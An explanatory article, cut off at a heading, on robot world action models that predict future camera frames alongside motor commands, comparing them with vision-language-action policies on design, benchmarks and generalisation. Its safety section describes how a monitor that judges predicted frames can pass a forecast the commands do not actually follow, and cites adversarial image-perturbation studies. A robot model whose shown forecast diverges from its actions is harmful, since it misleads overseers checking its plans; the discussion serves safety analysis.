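# Safety risks of robot world action models, which predict the future and act on it

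## What a world action model is and how it differs from a vision-language-action policy

A world action model (WAM) is a robot control program that predicts what the robot's cameras will see next and chooses the commands for its motors. Developers usually make a WAM from a video-generation model, a neural network that has learned from large collections of video how scenes change over time, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The main alternative is the vision-language-action (VLA) policy, where "policy" is the roboticists' term for any program that turns observations into commands. A VLA policy starts from a network that learned mostly from still images and text, and it produces commands directly from the camera image and a written instruction, without predicting future images.

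In October 2025 WAMs were still a small branch of VLA research. Within months they had become one of the two main routes towards general-purpose robots, according to *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, NVIDIA's review of the field. Their predictions matter for safety because a forecast of the robot's next movement might let a person or a program stop a dangerous action in time. But the forecast can be wrong, and other parts of the robot's software may rely on it.

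### One task under two policies

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table, a mug sits a few centimetres from the edge, and someone types "move the mug to the middle of the table".

A VLA policy takes in the current camera images and the instruction and outputs a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, such as moving the gripper forward, lowering it and closing the fingers. The robot carries out the chunk, and the policy then uses new camera images to produce the next one. This is called closed-loop control because each new decision uses fresh observations of what happened. If the gripper brushes the mug and pushes it closer to the edge, the next images show the new position and the next chunk can allow for it, but the policy makes no such correction until the current chunk ends. The VLA outputs only commands, so anyone who wants to know where the mug will end up has to work it out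 from a list of numbers or wait and watch.

A WAM takes in the same images and instruction. It outputs commands and also predicts the next camera images, which show the gripper closing around the mug, lifting it and putting it down in the middle of the table. Many papers call this the "imagined" future. Some WAMs generate it before the commands, some generate both together, and some predict the future only during training. The robot then carries out the chunk of commands, and the cycle starts again from real images.

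Predicting the future is extra work, but it lets a model learn from video. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that video of the changing world is abundant, while robot recordings that include the commands are scarce. A network trained on video has many chances to learn that a pushed mug slides and an unsupported one falls. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a VLA has to learn to recognise the scene, anticipate its physics and control the motors, all from one training signal.

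### The formulas

Four symbols are enough to state the difference. The observation o is what the robot's cameras currently show, sometimes with its joint positions. The instruction, or goal, is g. The action chunk a is a list of H commands, a₁ to a_H. The predicted future z is the upcoming frames or a compressed form of them. The expression p(x | y) means the probability of x given y.

A VLA policy draws its chunk from

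p(a | o, g).

Behaviour cloning trains a vision-language-action policy on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control through many tasks. An algorithm adjusts the network to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log p(a | o, g) over the recordings, where a is the command, o is the observation and g is the goal.

A WAM learns

p(z, a | o, g),

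the joint probability of a future and a chunk. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, a study of WAM security, use this notation. A forward model, which many authors simply call a world model, learns

p(z | o, a).

The forward model takes a chunk as input, to the right of the bar, and predicts its result, whereas the WAM outputs the chunk, to the left of the bar, along with the predicted future. In the mug example, the WAM generates a chunk and predicts the future that goes with it, which is a nominal prediction. To find out whether a particular chunk, perhaps a faster one or one from a different program, would knock the mug to the floor, an engineer needs a candidate-conditioned prediction, which holds that chunk fixed and predicts what follows.

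In theory, the joint distribution already determines what a given action would lead to, since dividing p(z, a | o, g) by p(a | o, g) gives p(z | o, a, g). But a trained WAM produces samples of z and a, not the probabilities needed for that division, so its developers have to train it separately to predict z for a fixed a. Moo Jin Kim and colleagues at NVIDIA and Stanford University do so in *Cosmos Policy* (2026). Half of each training batch trains their network as a policy, a quarter trains it as a forward model, and the last quarter trains it to estimate how well the task will turn out. They also found that demonstrations alone were not enough for good planning, because demonstrations cover successful outcomes. A model trained on few examples of falling mugs, for instance, has little basis for predicting a fall. They therefore added recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failures.

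The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

p(z, a | o, g) = p(z | o, g) · p(a | o, g, z)

p(z, a | o, g) = p(a | o, g) · p(z | o, a, g)

The upper line describes a system that predicts the scene first and then finds commands to match. The lower line describes a system that proposes commands first and then predicts their consequence. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, treat the pieces as separate training objectives, which a developer can combine:

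| Objective | What the network learns | What it gives for the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | p(a \| o, g) | The commands a human demonstrator would probably send |
| Video generation | p(z \| o, g) | The look of the table as the task proceeds |
| Inverse dynamics | p(a \| o, z, g) | The commands that would turn the present scene into a given later one |
| Forward dynamics | p(z \| o, a, g) | The mug's position after one particular chunk |

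Researchers disagree about which systems count as WAMs. The survey *World Action Models: The Next Frontier in Embodied AI* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) requires the policy itself to predict the future state and to tie its actions to that prediction, so an external simulator does not qualify. *World Action Models: A Survey* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) accepts any system in which the predicted future helps to produce, score or train the action, even if it has no video generator, but excludes a VLA that merely has an extra prediction task in training. NVIDIA defines a WAM as a policy that starts from a pretrained video or world model. For safety, the label matters less than whether the running robot produces a prediction and whether its commands depend on it.

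### Denoising

Most current WAMs produce their outputs by denoising, the technique behind image and video generators. An encoder first compresses the camera frames into arrays of numbers called latents, because full-size video would take too much computation. The encoder of Wan 2.1, a widely used open video generator, shrinks video by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width. The network then starts with random noise in place of the future latents or the commands, and removes the noise over several steps.

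Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, use a version called flow matching. Let y be the clean target, either a chunk or the latents of a future video, let ε be random noise, and let t be a number between 0 and 1. Training mixes the two into

y_t = (1 − t) · y + t · ε

and teaches the network to predict ε − y, the direction that leads from clean data to noise. The error is the squared distance between the predicted and the true direction. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0. Fast-WAM does this in ten steps and produces a chunk of 32 commands.

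One network can learn both video and commands because the same training rule works for both. Most of the computation goes to the video, which takes far more numbers to describe than a few dozen commands do. This is a problem because a robot cannot wait long for its next chunk of commands. Many of the differences among WAMs come from attempts to avoid this computation.

### Three designs

Cosmos Policy is an example of joint generation, in which one denoising process produces both the future and the action chunk. It uses NVIDIA's two-billion-parameter video generator, Cosmos-Predict2, with the architecture unchanged, and encodes joint states, actions and values as if they were video frames. For a robot with three cameras, the network works on a sequence of eleven latent frames. The first is a blank placeholder, and the next four hold the robot's current joint state and camera images. The sixth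 holds the action chunk, its numbers repeated to fill the frame. The last five hold the future joint state, three future camera images and a "value", the model's estimate of how well the task will go from there. The network receives the current frames without noise and denoises the rest.

Cosmos Policy predicts the future only at the end of the action chunk, with no frames in between. When it runs as a plain policy, the robot needs only the chunk, and the operator can discard the predicted future and value. It can also generate several candidate chunks, predict an outcome for each, and carry out the one with the highest value.

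Li, Zhang and colleagues at the company Robbyant built LingBot-VA, which predicts future video before it chooses an action. Its video stream, which began as the five-billion-parameter generator Wan 2.2, predicts the next few latent frames from past frames and commands. A smaller action stream then uses inverse dynamics to work out which commands would produce those frames. In the mug example, the video stream predicts the lifted mug and the action stream finds the movement that lifts it. The team trained the system on about 16,000 hours of robot recordings.

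To save time, LingBot-VA stops denoising the video after three steps, when it is a little over halfway done, but denoises the commands fully, in ten steps. During training, the developers added noise to the video so that the action stream would learn to cope with rough predictions. After each chunk, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory.

This replacement mattered when the developers let the model compute the next chunk while the robot was still carrying out the current one. In a simple version, the model tended to continue its own predicted video and ignore the latest real images, and the robot drifted off course. The developers fixed this by adding a forward-model step, in which the model takes the latest real observation, predicts the result of the commands under way, and plans from there.

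The design of Fast-WAM confines prediction to training. Yuan and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Galaxea AI trained one network on the sum of two errors,

L = L_act + λ · L_vid,

where L_act is the error on the commands, L_vid the error on the future video, and λ a weight that balances them. The video task shapes the network's internal features. Once training ends, the developers remove the part that generates future frames, and the network passes the current image through its video layers once and denoises only the commands. Fast-WAM came close to the other two designs on standard simulated tasks, although tests in *iWAM* (2026) put it well behind on unseen tasks and environments. At run time it has the same form as a VLA, p(a | o, g).

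### What the attention mask permits

A small part of the architecture, the attention mask, determines whether the commands can depend on the predicted future. These networks are transformers, which process data as a set of tokens. Some tokens represent patches of the current image, some represent patches of future frames, and some represent commands. In each layer, attention lets a token draw information from other tokens, and the mask specifies which tokens each one can draw from.

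The OpenWAM study by Wang and colleagues describes four modes, which differ in whether command tokens and future-video tokens can read each other. In the mutual mode, both read each other. In "action-sees-video", only the command tokens read the video tokens, and "video-sees-action" is the opposite. In the isolated mode, neither reads the other. All four can have the same training data and produce the same kinds of output. In the isolated mode, though, the predicted mug and the planned grip share only the current image and the instruction, so a system could display a predicted future that it did not use to generate its commands.

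Fast-WAM's attention mask lets both the future-video tokens and the command tokens read the current frame, but it blocks the command tokens from reading the future-video tokens. The developers can therefore delete the future-video tokens at run time without affecting the commands.

A policy's commands can have access to the predicted future without relying on it heavily. Tang and colleagues, a team led from Samsung, tested how much the commands use it by altering the predicted future in two working policies whose masks let the commands read it. In one test, they blended the future latents with up to 50% noise. The predicted actions changed by less than 1%, and success rates barely changed. In the other test, they kept the content the same but swapped the order of the two future frames. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of simulated humanoid tasks that resembled the training data, actions changed by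 a little over 2% and success fell by 6% to 11%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting and layout, actions changed by 13% to 14% and success fell by 24% to 32%.

These policies therefore responded to the order of events in the prediction but hardly to its exact content. A person who judges a plan by its predicted frames might rely on a detail that barely affects the robot's commands, such as a mug standing well clear of the edge. The experiment covered two policies from one framework with very short predictions, so other WAMs may behave differently.

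### From visual foresight to the models of 2026

The underlying idea is about ten years old. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine had a robot plan with a learned forward model. The robot learned to predict video from commands, using experience it had collected itself. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) explains that it then searched for the commands whose predicted result came closest to a goal set by a person, such as a target image. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023) introduced UniPi, which replaced this search with a video generator. The generator turned a text instruction into a video of the task being completed, and inverse dynamics recovered the commands from the video. One video could take a minute to generate, and the team warned that the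 model might invent objects or movements where the cameras saw only part of a scene. GR-1, from the same period, predicted future images and commands together. NVIDIA's review attributes the gap of several years that followed to a lack of tools. UniPi's developers had to train their video generator from scratch, which most robotics laboratories could not afford to do. Open generators such as Wan and Cosmos later gave other laboratories a starting point. LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy followed in January 2026, and DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter joint model, in February. Yuan and colleagues credit the DreamZero paper with the name "world action model". By July, LingBot-VA's developers had stopped adapting ready-made generators. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes version 2.0, a combined video and action model that they trained from scratch.

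### How researchers test these models

Most results on WAMs come from simulation, often from the LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0 benchmarks. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task. The Spatial suite varies how objects are arranged, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goal, and Long has tasks with several steps. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. Researchers run each task in tidy "clean" scenes and in randomised ones, where object positions and scene layout change from trial to trial.

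Both benchmarks report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. Top scores on LIBERO are already near the maximum, with Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA both averaging 98.5% and π0.5, a leading VLA, reaching 96.9%. Variants such as LIBERO-Plus exist partly because a policy can do well under the conditions it was trained in and badly in others. A success rate also leaves out much that matters for safety. A trial counts as a success even if the robot swings the mug past someone's face before setting it down in the middle of the table.

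Security researchers run the same benchmarks with altered camera images, and they state how much alteration they allow. This limit is the perturbation budget. If δ is the change to the image, the condition reads

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Digital images store brightness in each colour as a number from 0 to 255. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerTrace*, set ε at 4/255, so each value may move by at most four steps out of 255, or about 1.6% of the range. A person would have trouble noticing such a change. The budget limits the size of the change at each pixel and leaves the number of altered pixels open; all of them may change at once. A success rate under attack means little without it, since a larger budget gives an attacker more to work with.

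### The hope of inspecting a plan before the robot moves

A VLA gives no account of what it expects to happen. A WAM that generates a predicted future could, in principle, show its plan to a person or to a safety monitor, a separate check that can stop or replace an action before the robot carries it out. If the predicted frames showed the mug going over the edge, the monitor would reject the chunk and the mug would stay where it was. Dai and colleagues describe this as an apparent safety benefit that people often attribute to WAMs. The BadWAM study by Li and colleagues writes such a monitor as

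safe = M(z, g),

a function M of the predicted future and the instruction. The chunk a does not appear in the formula. The monitor judges the forecast, and its verdict carries over to the robot's movement only if the commands really lead to that forecast.

How much a monitor can inspect depends on the design. A prediction-first system such as LingBot-VA has to generate a future before it can act, so there is always a prediction to inspect. But the model leaves that prediction compressed and partly noisy. Getting clear pictures from it requires finishing the denoising and decoding the result, which uses up the time saved by stopping the denoising early. The finished pictures would also differ slightly from the prediction the action stream used.

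A joint system outputs a predicted future along with its commands, provided the operator keeps the prediction. Cosmos Policy can predict images from every camera, but only for the end of each chunk of commands. If the arm carried the mug out over the floor and back within one chunk, the final image would look harmless.

Fast-WAM predicts no future frames after training, so a monitor at run time would see only a list of commands, as with a VLA. Shen and colleagues observe that the field is moving towards generating less of the future. They place all three systems in a group they call "Latent-Only", whose members choose actions without first rendering the future as ordinary video. They describe the loss of direct visual interpretability as a trade-off for speed.

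A monitor's ability to check commands using the predicted future also depends on the mask, which controls whether the model can use that future to compute them. Of the eight models that Dai and colleagues examined, five did so: LingBot-VA, the joint version of Fast-WAM, a related model called Faster-WAM, and OpenWAM in its mutual and action-sees-video modes. Standard Fast-WAM and the other two OpenWAM modes did not. In OpenWAM's isolated mode, a monitor could find the predicted future safe even though nothing in the network tied the commands to it. Even in the five models with the connection, the monitor would see only a nominal prediction, and it would need a candidate-conditioned one to check the commands. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list the lack of an agreed measure of whether predicted futures match executed actions as one of the field's open problems.

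## The evidence that predicting the future makes robots more general

Robot engineers call a policy general if it can handle tasks, objects, rooms and even robot bodies that were missing from its training. The argument that WAMs can lead to such policies is that video is abundant while robot recordings are scarce. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, the company's own case for WAMs, says its open model Cosmos 3 was trained on 767 million images, 348 million videos of real-world motion and 8 million action samples, which is more than forty videos for every action sample.

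A network can learn much about predicting a scene from video that contains no commands, so video can stand in for robot recordings. Only inverse dynamics, the step from a predicted scene to matching commands, needs robot recordings. This step is also easier to learn, because two pictures of a gripper taken a second apart largely determine the movement between them. A VLA doesn't separate the two parts, so it needs robot recordings to learn the whole step from image to command. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A VLA can move a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned what she looks like from web images and how to move cans from robot data. But it fails to untie a shoelace if no robot recording shows that motion.

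### DreamZero

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA built DreamZero to test this argument on real robots. They started from the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 video generator and added small modules that read the robot's joint positions and read and write its commands. DreamZero generates video and commands together in 1.6-second chunks. It bases each chunk on up to about six seconds of earlier chunks, replacing their predicted images with real camera images, as LingBot-VA does.

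The team collected about 500 hours of recordings on the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places that included homes, restaurants, supermarkets and offices. It asked its operators for variety, whereas most robotics groups record the same task many times. As a result, the average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 small tasks.

For comparison, they trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on the same 500 hours. One version of each started with no robot training, and the other started from the official release, which had already learned from thousands of hours of recordings on many robots. All tests took place in new surroundings with new objects. The score was task progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is higher than a success rate.

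On ten kinds of tasks that appeared in the training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best VLA 27.4%. On ten tasks that did not, such as ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5%, against 16.3% for the pretrained VLAs and under 1% for those without earlier robot training. Each average is based on 80 trials, and scores varied widely between tasks. For example, DreamZero scored 85.7% at taking a hat off a mannequin. The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some of their partial credit.

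A second test used a single-armed Franka robot and DROID, a varied public dataset. On 20 tasks with verbs absent from DROID, DreamZero made 49% progress, π0.5 33% and GR00T 31%. For this test, the team also reported full successes. Out of 40 trials, two per task, DreamZero completed nine (22.5%), π0.5 three (7.5%) and GR00T five (12.5%). DreamZero was the most general of the three policies, but it failed to complete more than three quarters of its trials.

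The experiments on new robot bodies test the claim about video most directly. The team added short videos of nine of the unseen tasks to the training, without any commands. Twenty minutes of video of a different two-armed robot, called YAM, raised progress on the tasks from 38.3% to 55.4%, and twelve minutes of video of people raised it to 54.3%. The standard errors are about eight to ten points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and after the extra training the tasks were no longer new to the model. Still, a policy that learns only from commands could not have used these videos. In another experiment, 30 minutes of recordings with commands were enough to adapt DreamZero to control YAM itself, and it then handled pumpkins, teddy bears and other objects that were not in those recordings.

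Smaller experiments on easy pick-and-place tasks showed that the result depended on the variety of the training data, the model's size and the type of model. DreamZero made 50% progress after training on 500 hours of varied recordings, but 33% after training on 500 hours of repetitive ones. A 5-billion-parameter version made 21% progress because it more often predicted things that were not there, and its commands followed those false predictions. VLAs of both sizes scored zero after training on the varied recordings, often hovering near an object without touching it.

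The VLAs got that zero after training only on the varied set. VLAs routinely pick up objects when they have many demonstrations of the same task. The comparison therefore shows that a WAM can learn from varied data that a VLA fails to learn from. It is weaker evidence about which would perform better if each had the data that suits it. When the team fine-tuned the models on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of a single job, DreamZero and the pretrained VLAs did about equally well at folding shirts and clearing tables, though DreamZero still did much better at packing fruit.

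DreamZero's size made it slow. On one graphics processor, it at first needed 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk of actions that takes 1.6 seconds to carry out. The engineers cut this to 150 milliseconds by splitting the work between two high-end chips, reusing nearly identical denoising steps, lowering the numerical precision and training a variant that produces finished commands while its video is still mostly noise. On table clearing, this variant scored 74% with one denoising step, compared with 83% for the original with four.

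### Seven kinds of disturbance

Besides new tasks, another test of generality is whether a robot can still do a familiar task when conditions change. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested this in simulation in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* They used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with a single robot arm, and built a two-armed counterpart, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. Both benchmarks vary the camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the amount of image noise, and the layout, by adding irrelevant objects. The noise is random, so these tests don't cover images that an attacker has altered on purpose.

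The table gives success rates in percent for the main models. Motus and VLA-JEPA are hybrids that combine a vision-language model with training on future video.

| Policy | Type | Undisturbed | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Noise | Layout | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RoboTwin 2.0-Plus** | | | | | | | | |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.1 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 74.2 |
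| Motus | Hybrid | 87.0 | 21.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 43.1 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 78.4 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 65.6 | 23.2 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 49.7 | 34.8 | 53.1 |
| **LIBERO-Plus** | | | | | | | | |
| π0.5 | VLA | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| GE-Act | WAM | 94.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 | 95.8 | 90.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
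| VLA-JEPA | Hybrid | 97.2 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 91.8 | 65.8 | 83.9 | 77.9 |

A WAM leads on one benchmark and a VLA on the other. The team concludes that WAMs handle noise, lighting changes and clutter well, but still struggle with a moved camera or an unusual starting pose. Training on video seems to help less when the geometry of the scene changes.

Most of the lead that LingBot-VA, a WAM, had over π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus came from greater skill at the original tasks. It was already 13.7 points ahead without disturbances, and the disturbances widened the gap only to 15.6. On LIBERO-Plus, disturbances lowered Cosmos Policy's score by 16.3 points and π0.5's by only 11.2.

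LingBot-VA's RoboTwin benchmark score does not show how well the model would do at its faster setting for real robots. In the RoboTwin configuration, it took 5.2 seconds to compute each chunk, 83 times as long as π0.5. The faster setting took about half a second.

Success rates also don't measure how a robot affects the things around it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares robots' movements and reports that WAMs often made more progress with the target object and disturbed other objects less. That would be a safety advantage, but the evidence comes from simulation and public models, and it is a correlation, so it does not establish that prediction caused these differences.

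### Could training data explain the gap?

The models in these tests differ in much more than whether they predict the future. Zhang and colleagues list what each one learned from. Cosmos Policy started as a video generator and then trained directly on 185 demonstrations of the test tasks. LingBot-VA trained on 16,000 hours of recordings from many robots between those two stages. π0.5 learned from recordings of many robots, including about 400 hours from mobile robots, along with web images, captions, questions about pictures and spoken instructions.

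Data could easily account for π0.5's lead on LIBERO-Plus. Its predecessor π0 scored 53.6% there in an earlier evaluation and 69.4% when the Huawei team retested it, so π0.5 improved on it by at least 16 points, though both are VLAs. The gap between the best VLA and the best WAM in the table is much smaller on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues accept that varied data can make up for the lack of explicit prediction. They think the advantage of WAMs is that they need little robot data, and Cosmos Policy's score of 82.2% after 185 demonstrations supports this.

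LingBot-VA's lead on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, in turn, might come from its 16,000 hours of robot recordings and owe little to video. A later paper, *ΔWAM* (2026), weakens that explanation. It describes a WAM that learned from the benchmark's own demonstrations, with no earlier robot training, and reached 79.3%, five points above LingBot-VA.

These scores vary between papers. *ResWAM* (2026) lists Cosmos Policy at 71.5% on LIBERO-Plus, almost 11 points below the Huawei figure. LingBot-VA scores 69.5% in *Faster-WAM* (2026) but 35.1% in a study whose researchers trained it themselves. The benchmark's instructions have also contained errors, and *La-JEPA* (2026) rescores several released models with both the original and a corrected set. A difference of three or four points between two papers therefore means little.

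The OpenWAM study by Wang and colleagues makes a fairer comparison, between Fast-WAM and StarVLA, a VLA, because neither had any robot training before the benchmark tasks. Fast-WAM did better under the conditions it had trained in, but StarVLA did better under other conditions, scoring 74.1% on LIBERO-Plus against Fast-WAM's 51.5%. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from video.

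The team offers two explanations. One is that errors build up when a model predicts many frames ahead. Fast-WAM generates no future frames at run time, so this could affect it only through its training. The other is that models trained to predict detailed images become sensitive to the camera and to noise. Fast-WAM fell to 16.4% with a moved camera and 37.7% with noise, and the team's own model, OpenWAM-α, fell to 33.8% and 39.8%. ImageWAM, which learns to predict a single future image instead of a video, kept 80.8% and 93.8%. Evidently, only some WAMs have the resistance to noise that the Huawei team observed.

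Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, argue that the usual comparison bundles three choices: which pretrained network to start from, what to learn from the recorded future, and what to keep at run time. They varied only the training goal of each policy. Their networks learned "foresight", which means using the current image to predict a compressed description of the recorded future rather than to generate images. A small add-on makes this prediction, and the developers delete it after training.

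On a fixed set of 1,506 disturbed LIBERO-Plus tasks, Fast-WAM scored 45.6% when it learned from commands alone, 55.3% when it also learned to generate video, and 64.5% with the best version of foresight. ImageWAM scored 61.4%, 65.3% and 80.0% under the same three conditions. To isolate the role of the future, a control compared two foresight targets of the same kind in Fast-WAM. The target taken from later frames gave a score of 55.6%, while the one describing the current frame gave 44.6%, no better than with commands alone.

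Learning to predict made these policies more general, and they did not have to generate pictures to benefit. They may not need to start from a video generator either. The team gave the same training to a vision-language model with two billion parameters, effectively making it a VLA that also learned to predict the future, and it scored 81.1%. Its architecture differs from that of the other policies, so the experiment does not show how much the starting network contributed, but it does show that VLAs can also gain from prediction.

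### Predicted videos that a robot could not follow

If video carries knowledge about new tasks, a good video of a new task should contain enough information to perform the task. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* by separating the two halves of a WAM. For the inverse-dynamics half, they trained a model called AoE ("Align Once, Evaluate Everywhere") on 9,637 hours of robot recordings, then kept it fixed. AoE infers how the gripper moved between two frames. It describes the movement relative to the camera, so one model can serve robots with different coordinate systems.

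The researchers first tested AoE on simulated LIBERO tasks that it had not trained on. Replaying the recorded commands completed 72.3% of trials, which sets a rough ceiling. Commands that AoE recovered from the recorded images completed 57.0%. Without changing AoE, the researchers then replaced the recorded images with videos from two generators, Cosmos and Wan 2.2, which had trained on other LIBERO tasks. Success fell to 0.4% with Cosmos and 0.3% with Wan 2.2. Even with fifty attempts per trial, it reached only 5.9% and 4.6%.

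Only the images had changed, so the fault was in the predicted videos. They looked plausible as a whole, but the generators had used their capacity on the background. The grippers were flat, the fingers were in physically impossible positions, and some objects did not match the scene in front of the camera. A viewer can overlook these flaws, but they make a robot that copies the movement close its fingers in the wrong place.

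The remedy was to let AoE act as a teacher while the generators trained. Let o be the current frame, x the recorded later frame and x̂ the predicted one. Write f(o, x) for AoE's output on a pair of frames, and v for the target that corresponds to the true command. The added training error, averaged over the recordings, is

L_VITA = ‖f(o, x̂) − f(o, x)‖² + ‖f(o, x̂) − v‖².

The left-hand term is large when AoE infers a different movement from the predicted frame than from the real one, and the right-hand term is large when it infers the wrong command. An error in the wallpaper hardly changes AoE's output, so it adds almost nothing to the generator's penalty, whereas a misplaced finger adds a lot. With this addition, Wan 2.2's videos led to success in 47.0% of trials and Cosmos's videos in 51.7%, close to the 57.0% for real recordings.

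A generator trained and tested with AoE might improve only by adapting to AoE. Results from complete WAMs are evidence against this, because these models choose commands with their own action modules at run time. The same training raised LingBot-VA's score on LIBERO-Plus from 35.1% to 47.2%. On RoboTwin's harder, randomised scenes, its score rose from 19.2% to 31.6%, although it had trained only on clean scenes. These figures also show that the near-zero scores are specific to ordinary video generators joined to a separate decoder, since complete WAMs scored higher even before the change.

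AoE began to help LingBot-VA only after the teacher had been trained on between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Poorly trained teachers made the policy worse than having no teacher. Video supplied a general picture of the task, but the details that determine whether a grasp succeeds still came from thousands of hours of robot data.

Ye and colleagues saw the same weakness in DreamZero. Most of its failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then carried out the mistaken motion. They find this encouraging because a better video model should produce a better robot. It also means that the robot acts directly on confident errors in the prediction.

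### Results on real robots

Simulators simplify friction, contact and lighting, so a ranking from simulation may not hold on a real robot. In *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Fast-WAM succeeded in 90.6% of simulated trials on RoboTwin 2.0 and π0.5 in 79.8%. The ranking reversed on a real UR7e arm, where each method was given 50 demonstrations of each of five tasks: pushing a block, stacking cups, putting a ring on a peg, covering a block with a cup, and grasping fruit. In 200 trials per method, π0.5 succeeded in 59.5%, Fast-WAM in 48.5% and DiT4DiT, another WAM, in 29.0%. Fast-WAM beat π0.5 only at covering the block.

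The team's own WAM, also called WAtcher, has the best result in the table, at 74.0%, so the table does not simply favour VLAs. Wang and colleagues also found that WAMs did better than VLAs on a real Franka arm.

| Test on a real robot | Measure | WAMs | VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: AgiBot G1, 10 new tasks | Task progress | DreamZero 39.5% | Best pretrained VLA 16.3% |
| Ye and colleagues: Franka, 20 tasks with new verbs | Success rate | DreamZero 22.5% | GR00T N1.6 12.5%, π0.5 7.5% |
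| Wang and colleagues: Franka, 6 tasks | Success rate | OpenWAM-α 82.5%, LingBot-VA 77.5% | π0.5 55.0% |
| Shan and colleagues: UR7e, 5 tasks | Success rate | WAtcher 74.0%, Fast-WAM 48.5%, DiT4DiT 29.0% | π0.5 59.5% |

In every row the winner is the model that the testers built. Testers know their own system best and have the most reason to tune it. Among the other models, LingBot-VA beat π0.5 in one laboratory, and Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT lost to π0.5 in another. LingBot-VA had thousands of hours of prior robot training and Fast-WAM had none, which again suggests that training data explains the difference. But the two laboratories used different arms and tasks, and nobody has run all of these models side by side on one real robot.

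The rows also measure different kinds of generality. Only Ye and colleagues tested tasks that the robot had never practised. The other two teams fine-tuned each model on the tasks being tested, so their results mostly show how well a policy learns a task from a limited number of demonstrations. Shan and colleagues went further in simulation, with only ten demonstrations for each of seven tasks. If video can replace robot data, WAMs should do especially well in this test. WAtcher scored 82.4%, π0.5 81.1%, LingBot-VA 79.4% and Fast-WAM 68.3%. The small version of Cosmos 3 scored 59.0%, despite its millions of training videos.

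### The field in late 2026

Other groups can now build on much of this work. Ye and colleagues released DreamZero's weights and the code to run it, and NVIDIA offers Cosmos 3 as an open foundation. The OpenWAM team published its weights, data recipes, training software and test protocols. OpenWAM-α was trained on about 6,400 hours of data, and 30% of its training samples came from first-person videos of people at work, which contain no robot commands.

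Across eight simulated benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found no substantial overall gap between VLAs and WAMs. VLAs remain strong where their developers have gathered enough robot data. On the LIBERO-Plus ranking in the OpenWAM study, the VLA Qwen-RobotManip leads with 89.0%, and the best WAM, ABot-M0.5, has 83.4%. The same team's experiments suggest that WAMs need such data too. With a fixed budget of 600 hours, extra training on robot recordings and first-person video improved performance mainly under unfamiliar conditions.

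The families are also becoming less distinct. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes UniWAM, which adds a reasoning module to a video generator and an action predictor. It also describes DreamGen, which uses a video model to generate training data for other policies. A VLA trained on that data can benefit from the video model without predicting the future itself.

Speed has improved faster than reliability. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports that DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, while traditional robot controllers update roughly fifty times a second. By November, Shan and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter WAM that needed 92 milliseconds per decision. Success on varied real tasks has been much harder to achieve. OpenWAM-α ranks first on RoboDojo, a set of 18 real two-armed tasks on which three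 VLAs (X-VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and GalaxeaVLA) each completed fewer than 5% of trials.

These figures all come from research trials, where conditions can be easier than in everyday use. In every OpenWAM test, including those on real robots, the arm stood still whenever it ran out of commands until the model had computed the next chunk. Unlike blocks and cups on a table, a person reaching across it would keep moving during such a pause.

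## Fast-WAM: does the robot need to predict while it acts?

In most WAMs, when the robot pauses between chunks, it is mostly waiting for the model to generate the future. Yuan and colleagues built Fast-WAM to test whether this step is worth the wait. Video prediction might help a robot in two ways. Learning to predict could teach the network how objects move, which would be useful even if the robot never generated another frame. Generating video at run time could also help by giving the robot a picture of the next moment to work towards. Earlier WAMs both learned to predict video and generated it at run time, so their scores could not show how much each helped.

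### Four versions of one model

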